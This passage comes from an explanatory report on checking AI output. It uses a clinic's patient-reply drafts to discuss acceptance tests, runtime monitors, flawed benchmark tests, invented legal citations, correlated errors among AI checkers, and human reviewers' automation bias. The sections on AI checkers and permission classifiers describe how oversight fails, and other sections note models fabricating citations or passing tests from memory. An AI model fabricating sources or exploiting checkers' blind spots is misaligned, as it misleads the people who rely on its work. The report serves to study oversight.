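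The calculation assumes that the routines and the test fail independently. Melliar-Smith considers this unrealistic for design errors, because programmers who work from a wrong specification will build the mistake into the primary, the alternate and the test. He concludes that recovery blocks alone can't make flight-control software reliable enough. He sees a more modest use for them in keeping an old, thoroughly verified version as the alternate while engineers improve the primary. Johnson notes in *Software Design Techniques* that recovery also becomes complicated once a failed routine has affected the equipment it controls. For the same reason, the clinic has to run its test before it sends the reply.

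### Runtime monitors

An acceptance test examines a finished result, while a runtime monitor is a small program that continuously checks a complex one as it runs. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built a monitor for software that detects pedestrians from a car's camera. They call their approach FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment).

It begins with engineers turning a vague requirement, such as "detect pedestrians reliably", into a rule about measurements over time. One of their examples is

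G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8))

G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". So whenever the detector labels an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, its confidence in that label must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. Software generates the monitor from the rule. If the detector breaks the rule, the monitor can trigger a controlled stop, switch to a simpler backup or reduce speed. It also saves the data from the incident so engineers can retrain the detector or revise the rule.

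Yang and Wang tested the monitor in a driving simulator. Their rule required the detector's confidence to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed without any internal sign of trouble in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures (93.5%). The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, which gives an upper bound of 3.6% on its false-alarm rate in those conditions. It used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

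In one run, the car turned into low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The output for those frames omitted her but contained nothing false. The monitor caught the omission because it had tracked her in earlier frames and she had not left the area. If the detector had never picked her up, the monitor would have had no earlier track to check the output against.

Both misses occurred because the rule covered only confidence and consistency, and the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". That is easy to check in a simulator, which records what every object is, but checking it on a road would require another way to identify the object.

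In 2018 a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. According to the sequence Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, the car's software labelled her a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and "unknown" in the 5.6 seconds before impact, but never a pedestrian, so a rule about objects labelled "pedestrian" would not have applied to her. Her labels might have violated a rule against rapid changes, but they could be checked only because the car had detected her.

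FAME is a proof of concept, with one simulator, one detector and one family of rules. With only 31 failures, the 95% range for the catch rate runs from about 79% to 99%, even if the scenarios were a fair sample of difficult driving. Yang and Wang give no false-alarm figure for the difficult runs, where false alarms seem most likely. They measured whether the monitor flagged a failure, but not whether a car could then have stopped in time.

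### When the reference is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used to measure how well their models write software. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model reads the report and changes the code. The change is then checked against hidden tests taken from the project's own fix, and it counts as correct if it passes them.

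OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details that the problem never specified. One set of tests required a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug and still fail. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things the problem didn't ask for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs, so models that fixed only the described bug failed on the other two. The remaining seven had various other faults.

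The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model often failed. If the other 362 were sound, the overall figure would be about 16%. These flaws remained even though OpenAI had created the set in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidates and remove the flawed ones. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but, according to NeuronFeed, later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

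Passing the tests could also be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the problems or their solutions from memory.

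Auditors who start from failures mostly find tests that reject correct work. To find tests that accept wrong work, they need to examine passes as well. Melliar-Smith noticed the same imbalance in recovery blocks, where the error log shows when an acceptance test is too strict but has no entry for a wrong result that passed. The clinic's Friday review has this weakness because the manager reads only held drafts. To learn about the eight wrong replies that go out each day, she would have to read some of the drafts the program passed.

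### Invented citations in court

Some AI outputs can be checked against a good reference that is easy to consult. In court filings, for example, lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and AI systems sometimes invent these decisions. Anyone can look up a decision by name, often for free, to see whether it exists.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. An early entry, *Mata v. Avianca* from June 2023, lists ten cases fabricated by ChatGPT. The database had 116 entries when the software developer Willison (2025) wrote about it in May 2025, and about 712 by that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal-technology vendor Vaquill gives the count on 10 October 2026 as 2,184, including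 1,492 in the United States.

These numbers don't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI, and some of the growth may reflect judges and opponents looking harder. But they show that many people file without making an easy check. In an analysis that Willison quotes, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found that people representing themselves account for most of the US cases. They can look up a case name as easily as a lawyer can, but may find it much harder to judge whether the decision helps them.

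Looking up the name is also only part of the check.

| Error | Comparison that would catch it |
|---|---|
| The decision does not exist | Look it up in a database of decisions |
| The source exists, but the citation has the wrong title, author or date | Compare each detail with the source |
| The decision exists but does not support the argument | Read the decision |
| The filing leaves out a decision that goes against it | Search for relevant decisions without relying on the draft |

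Charlotin lists a British tribunal case of November 2025 in which a lawyer cited one invented decision and misrepresented four real ones. Looking up the names would have caught only the invented one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites court rules that require filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Those rules don't clearly cover a contrary decision that the filing leaves out. AI systems can still hallucinate when they have access to the reference. UNC Law Library also cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

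In May 2025 the law firm Latham & Watkins had to explain a faulty citation in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case in which it was defending the AI company Anthropic. One of its lawyers, Ivana Dukanovic, told the court in a written declaration that she had given Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, a link to a real journal article and asked it to format the citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The firm's manual citation check missed this error, along with wording errors that Claude had introduced in other citations. Because the link worked, a reader who followed it would have had to compare the article's title and authors with the footnote to notice the mistake.

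## When one AI system checks another

The third premise is that checkers catch enough errors. The clinic might use a second AI system to catch some of the eight wrong drafts a day that its program misses. This system would cost much less than a nurse, work at any hour and need no separate rule for each kind of error.

The clinic could check each draft by asking the model that wrote it whether the reply is safe, by asking another company's model, or by having a model consult an outside source, such as a medical guideline, before judging. In the first two cases, the model can compare the draft only with what it learned in training. A model that learned something false about a drug will probably approve the same falsehood when it rereads its draft, and another company's model may have learned it from the same text.

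*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two arrangements using 37 models and nine sets of problems. Models judged their own answers, answers from related models and answers from unrelated ones. The paper measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. If a model is right 70% of the time and 85% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

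Models gained the least from rereading their own answers and the most from having an unrelated model check them. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong answer the more closely it resembled what they would have written. The strongest models gained almost nothing from rereading, possibly because they already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 73% to 96% of answers from the two stronger families, compared with 1% to 2% from the two older ones. Checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall, where judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Many of the clinic's questions are closer to factual recall.

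### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose the clinic finds an AI checker that misses 10% of errors of every kind. Of the 20 wrong drafts a day, two get through. The clinic then adds a second checker with the same miss rate and holds a draft if either one objects:

wrong replies sent = errors × share the first checker misses × share of those that the second also misses

If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 10% of the two wrong drafts a day that the first one misses, so one wrong reply goes out every five days on average. If it misses half of them instead, one goes out every day. Each checker catches 90% of wrong drafts in both cases, so the clinic couldn't tell which case it is in by testing them separately.

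Researchers often report this dependence as a correlation, φ, which is 0 when misses are independent and 1 when two checkers miss exactly the same errors. For two checkers that each miss a share m of errors,

share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses = m + φ × (1 − m)

With m at 10%, a second checker that misses half of what the first missed has a φ of 0.44.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

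Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. They had hoped that N-version programming, which takes a majority vote among separately written programs, would be very reliable because the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had tested much more heavily.

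Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, more than one student made the same kind of mistake in the required test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They measured the angle the points form, which can be either 0 or 180 degrees, but allowed for only one of these. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be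 less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless, and they had tried just one fairly small problem.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Using different languages made little difference. Shape of Code reports between 424 and 426 shared failures within each language, so nearly all of these failures must have occurred on the same inputs in all three languages.

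Voting still helped. In the million tests, a single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times, about two-thirds fewer. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared faults they found. Ron and colleagues' finding gives the clinic a reason to check its own instructions. If the drafting model and the checker both receive a vague rule about which symptoms are "urgent", they may misread it in the same way.

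### Shared mistakes in language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. With three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance.

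Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs. Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

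A checker that shares a mistake with the system it checks will mark that mistake as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company. Stronger models also lost marks for correct answers to questions the grader had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when nine models graded written answers from 39 others without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model. But the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers could grade objectively, while the Qwen model scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes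 resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Better models may therefore improve checking less than hoped, though they also make fewer mistakes. The researchers found a correlation between similarity and biased grading, but acknowledge that they did not show that one causes the other.

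More recent measurements point the same way:

| Study | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Legal questions | Models that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | Forecasting | Errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) | Rough numerical estimates | Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from one model, and 0.59 between different models |

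The forecasting figure needs some care because an unexpected event makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction. Even so, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The estimation study is the most relevant to rereading. At a correlation of 0.91, 30 answers from one model provide about as much information as 1.1 independent answers.

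Models may sometimes appear to make the same errors because the answer key is wrong, which makes every model that gives the right answer look mistaken. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of its items as possibly mislabelled, but removing them made little difference. The problem is harder to rule out when the task is a matter of judgment. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge were wrong in the same places, but could not determine whether the judges shared a blind spot or the human graders had followed unwritten conventions.

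### Panels of judges

If one AI checker isn't enough, the clinic could ask nine and take a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested such a panel, using models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

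effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured it at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, about the same as its best member's 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible readings. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes when the judges chose the better of two responses.

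*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a similar result for 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote discards the right answer whenever most of the models share a mistake.

The clinic doesn't have to use a majority vote, because it can send doubtful drafts to a nurse. If it holds a draft whenever any checker objects, one model can stop an error the others miss, though the nurses will see more false alarms. This still doesn't help when all the models miss the same error. If Kohli's correlation of 0.39 applied to two of the clinic's checkers, each with a 10% miss rate, the second would miss about 45% of what the first missed. About 0.9 wrong replies a day would go out, compared with 0.2 if the checkers' misses were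 independent.

### Retrying until a draft passes

An automated checker also makes it easy for the system to keep writing new drafts until one passes. This saves nurses' time, but on hard questions it can undo most of the checker's benefit.

Suppose the system gets a certain question wrong 95% of the time, and the checker passes 10% of wrong drafts and 95% of right ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 950 are wrong and 95 of those pass. The other 50 are right and 47.5 of those pass. So 95 of the 142.5 accepted drafts, or 67%, are wrong. In general,

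share of accepted drafts that are wrong = e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

where e is the error rate on that question, a is the share of wrong drafts that pass and b is the share of right drafts that pass. The number of tries does not appear in the formula. More tries only make it more likely that the system ends up with an accepted draft. Each try has a 14.25% chance of passing, so it takes seven on average, and with unlimited tries every such question eventually gets an accepted draft. With only one try, 86% of these questions would have gone to a nurse.

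The earlier calculation for recovery blocks assumed that every redraft had the average error rate of 2%, which is too optimistic if errors cluster on hard questions, because the checker then rejects drafts on those questions most often. Suppose 20 of the clinic's 1,000 daily questions are as hard as this one, and the system errs on only 0.1% of the others but still makes about 20 errors in its first drafts. The table shows what happens if the clinic allows more tries and sends a nurse any question whose drafts all fail the check.

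| Tries allowed | Questions left for a nurse each day | Wrong replies sent each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 17 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 13 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 10.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 13.4 |

The first retry seems the easiest to justify. Most of the 67 held drafts are correct replies that the checker rejected by mistake, and a second try clears nearly all of those. The remaining questions are mostly hard ones, and 31% of the drafts that pass on the third try are wrong. A clinic that tracked only the number of held drafts would see it fall with each added try and could miss these errors. The exact figures depend on how the errors cluster and on each redraft having a fresh chance of passing.

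In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same problem in practice. They had models write short programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then ran a more thorough set on the programs that passed. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the first set and failed the second. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by a stronger model, however many tries they had. When the researchers took into account the harm from each faulty program that passed, the best number of tries was often below ten. If the harm from a faulty program exceeded the benefit of a correct one, the best number could be zero.

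*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that generating more solutions did not close the gap between automatic and manual grading, and that false passes were more common on harder problems. Stroebl and colleagues make an exception for checkers that never pass a wrong answer, such as programs that verify mathematical proofs. With these checkers, the only consequence of a rejected answer is that the system has to try again.

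### An audit of cancer guidelines

AI checkers can find errors that people have missed. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) used two models to audit 28 recently updated German-language cancer guidelines. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read each guideline and listed suspected errors, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high then verified and filtered the list. The researchers checked every remaining item themselves.

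The models found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline, mostly grammatical mistakes and misspelled medical terms. They also found substantive errors in most of the guidelines, even though human reviewers had already approved the documents. One error in the formula for a leukaemia risk score could have led a doctor to class a high-risk patient as low-risk. An audit cost less than 50 cents per guideline and took 10 to 15 minutes of human checking.

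This shows that the models found real errors, but not how many they missed. Nobody reread the 28 guidelines in full, so the catch rate is unknown. It is also unclear how much the second model contributed. A model that only filters another's list can remove false alarms, but it can't recover an error the first model never listed. The clinic would have a similar problem if it held a draft only when both checkers flagged it. If each checker independently missed 10% of errors, together they would miss 19%, or almost four of the 20 wrong drafts.

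The models' instructions also mattered. In a separate task, Knauer and colleagues asked the models to draft an update to a lymphoma guideline, without telling them to look for errors. The output repeated an invalid clinical trial number, NCT0308190, from a published article. These registry numbers have eight digits after the letters and this one has seven, so a simple rule could have caught it. A model that can find errors when asked to audit a text may still copy them when doing another task.

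### Making a checker more independent

The most promising way to make a checker more independent is to give it information that the first system did not have. In another part of the guideline study, Gemini extracted facts from 80 cancer trials, and its accuracy rose from 82.3% to 94.8% when it could search the web. The task was extraction, not checking, but the result suggests how much an outside source can add to what a model learned in training. The source must be separate from the one the first system used. If the drafting system took a dose from the clinic's outdated medication list, a checker that reads the same list will approve it.

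It also helps to choose a checker that makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Lu and colleagues recommend one whose answers differ from that system's, and advise against having strong reasoning models check themselves. They also recommend choosing tasks where checking is easier than answering. The clinic could apply this by splitting a broad question, such as whether a reply is safe, into narrower ones. A model can compare a list of symptoms with a written list of emergency signs more easily than judge the whole reply from memory. The clinic could also have the checker read the patient's message and decide how urgent it is before seeing the draft reply, so that a confident draft is less likely to sway it.

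The clinic should then measure how often the two checkers miss the same errors. It could plant 200 known errors in old drafts and run both checkers on them. If the first misses 20, the second checker's performance on those 20 matters more than its overall catch rate. If the second misses ten of them, the best estimate is that it misses half of what the first one misses, but with only 20 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. A more precise estimate would require many more planted errors, and they would have to resemble the system's real errors.

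## When people check the output

A person can bring information that neither the drafting model nor an AI checker has. A nurse at the clinic, for example, may know the patient and can phone the doctor. The clinic might therefore ask her to read all 988 drafts that the program passes each day, hoping she will catch the eight wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, lists human oversight among the most often proposed safeguards. Researchers have tested human oversight by giving reviewers outputs with known errors and counting how many they catch.

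### Eighteen messages, four errors

Biro and colleagues published the experiment closest to the clinic's situation in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they had 20 practising primary care physicians from around Baltimore and Washington each review 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained a serious error. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

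Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited. So at least four physicians, and perhaps as many as eight, edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. A clinic therefore can't assume that a nurse who has edited a draft has also checked it.

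PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, a catch rate of about one-third. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. The catch rate is more informative, because the chance of correcting every draft depends heavily on how many errors each physician faced. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors will still miss at least one of four about a third of the time. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

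If the clinic's nurse did as well as these physicians, she would catch between two and three of the eight wrong drafts that the program passes each day, and about five would still reach patients. Without the program, she would face all 20 wrong drafts, and about 13 would reach patients. The program alone therefore does better than the nurse alone, and using both works best.

A program could also have caught two of the four errors in the experiment by looking up the medicine's name and the current vaccine schedule. Catching the other two required someone to judge symptoms, and the clinic most needs a nurse for errors like these. Only five of the 20 physicians noticed the problem with the ketoacidosis draft.

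### From 22% to 2%

Four faulty drafts out of 18 is an error rate of 22%. The clinic's system makes errors in 2% of drafts, and once the program has removed 12 of the 20 errors, only 0.8% of the drafts that reach the nurse are wrong. She would read about 120 correct drafts for each wrong one.

Biro and colleagues suspected that the physicians in their study had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a system that is right 98% of the time should make reviewers even less vigilant.

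Rarity can also lower the catch rate when attention stays the same. Suppose the nurse forms a degree of suspicion, x, about each draft and holds the draft if x is high enough. The scores of correct drafts follow a bell curve centred on 0. Wrong drafts look more suspicious on average, and their scores follow a curve of the same width centred on 2, where one unit is one standard deviation. A score of x is then e^(2x − 2) times as common among wrong drafts as among correct ones. If p is the share of drafts that are wrong, and the nurse wants to be right as often as possible, she should hold a draft when

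p × e^(2x − 2) > 1 − p

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives her threshold:

x > 1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) / p)

The threshold for checking rises as errors become rarer, because a draft that looks slightly odd is then more likely to be correct.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Threshold | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts held, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 159 |
| 22%, as in the experiment | 1.63 | 65% | 52 |
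| 2%, as at the clinic | 2.95 | 17% | 1.6 |
| 0.8%, after the program | 3.40 | 8% | 0.3 |

The nurse is equally good at telling right drafts from wrong ones in every row. The percentages are only illustrative because the two curves are invented, but the catch rate would fall in the same way if the curves were closer together or further apart. Better prevention leaves the reviewer less to add, but it still helps, since fewer wrong drafts go out in the last row than in the row above it.

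The clinic can lower the nurse's threshold by telling her that a missed error matters more than a needless delay. If she treats one missed error as equal to 14 needless holds, her threshold at 2% matches the one in the 22% row, and she again catches 65% of the errors. She would also hold about 51 correct drafts a day.

Other differences between the experiment and real work might raise the catch rate. The physicians had never met the patients, and their mistakes could harm nobody. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In hospitals that tried the drafts on real messages, clinicians used few of them and edited nearly all of those they sent. This suggests more caution than Biro's physicians showed, although many of the edits may have concerned tone or length. Biro and colleagues tested only one error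 rate, so their experiment can't show whether the nurse would catch more or less than one-third of the errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. It differs from inattention, because a nurse can read a draft carefully and still abandon her own correct judgment in favor of what the draft says.

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Sánchez reports that their accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong, and that another study found a similar fall when the AI missed a cancer. The AI's error in the second study was an omission, like a warning left out of a draft. Sánchez treats these results as signals rather than proof because they come from single studies or simulated reading sessions.

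A later randomised trial isolates the effect better. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes how 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions, while the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors inserted by the researchers. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the faulty suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, the trial can't show whether training helps, but this course did not fully protect them.

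Some people and tasks seem more vulnerable to wrong AI advice than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. In other studies, trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong advice more often, and people deferred more when an answer was harder to verify. That last finding is a problem for the clinic, because its program already handles the drafts that are easy to verify and leaves the nurse with the rest.

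### Approving by habit

Some reviewers stop reading altogether. Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a user's computer, and by default it originally asked for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. They may be approving without reading, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. A better clue is that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They evidently do object when they have something substantial to read, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Anthropic also found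 that 62% of users had at some point dropped part of the check, either by using a mode without permission requests or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

The company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

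Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated classifier that it wanted to use in place of human approval. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The published counts also show how much the people would have added to it:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, so people and programs can evidently miss the same things, as two AI checkers do. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

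The study has clear limits. Anthropic published it to justify a product change, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect a change in which testers were counted, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands the classifier blocked. Even so, most testers approved the dangerous commands, which were designed to be obvious. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

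The clinic's nurse would click "send" more than 900 times a day. If she falls into the same habit, late in the day she could catch a much smaller share of errors than the one-third that Biro's physicians caught over 18 messages.

### Where review works

Reviewers can sometimes check output well even when errors are rare and checking has become routine. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system that drafts emergency department discharge notes. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote notes for 50 past cases without AI, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases.

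Only one of the 50 drafts contained an invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. That 2% rate matches the clinic's error rate, yet five of the six physicians removed the invention. The one who left it in was the least experienced. Six readings of a single error are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to more than 99%.

The order of the tasks may explain part of the success. Each physician had already written a note about the same patient that did not mention a splint, and could compare the draft with it. Biro's physicians had no earlier note of their own to use for comparison.

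Speech recognition gives reviewers a similar advantage. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI note-taking in healthcare. Its strongest figure in favour of human checking comes from notes that software transcribed from speech, where checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are the shares of notes with at least one such error, reviewers cleared about seven in eight of the affected notes.

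A doctor who dictated a note has some memory of what it should say, and many transcription errors look wrong on the page. O'Kane and colleagues mention an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day, which one system transcribed as at least ten minutes, an error an orthodontist would probably notice. The starting error rate was also very high, so reviewers had good reason to expect mistakes.

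People checking the output have less help when a language model summarises a conversation and leaves something out. The same review cites figures showing that 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content and 3.45% of transcript sentences were affected by omissions. Researchers judged 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or care. O'Kane and colleagues think omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

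Time pressure may weaken review too. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) gave ten trainee doctors in New York ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to edit a summary of the hospital stay. The trainees didn't know whether a physician or an AI had written each summary. Senior doctors then compared the edited summaries in pairs. They found the AI versions more complete but slightly more likely to contain invented or wrong statements. When judging those errors, they preferred the physician's version in 52 of 200 comparisons, the AI version in 19, and neither in 129.

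Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. But the ratings covered only the edited summaries, so the AI drafts may have contained more errors to begin with. The models dated from 2023, and the researchers blamed many of the mistakes on a workaround that newer models don't need.

### Reviewers who reject correct answers

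A reviewer can also turn a correct output into a wrong one. With the nurse checking after the program, the number of wrong replies that patients receive each day is

wrong replies = 8 × (1 − nurse's catch rate) + 980 × share of correct drafts she spoils

If she catches one-third of the errors, she removes 2.7 a day. She would add more errors than she removed if she introduced one into more than about 1 in 370 of the 980 correct drafts.

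Song and colleagues found a hint of this effect. Independent doctors rated the notes for correctness on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. They gave the raw AI drafts 4.45, the edited drafts 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. The raters often disagreed about correctness, and the gap between raw and edited drafts was no longer significant when the researchers used only each rater's first look at a case. This is weak evidence that editing did harm. Editing made the notes more concise, but it seems to have added little to their correctness.

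An essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, quoted in Medical Economics, claims that having people correct AI errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" when the AI alone is consistently better than people alone. One problem is that people often distrust good advice. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' synopsis of the essay, reports that 75% of studies on algorithmic advice find such aversion, which is strongest among experts. A trial that Sánchez describes fits the essay's argument. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

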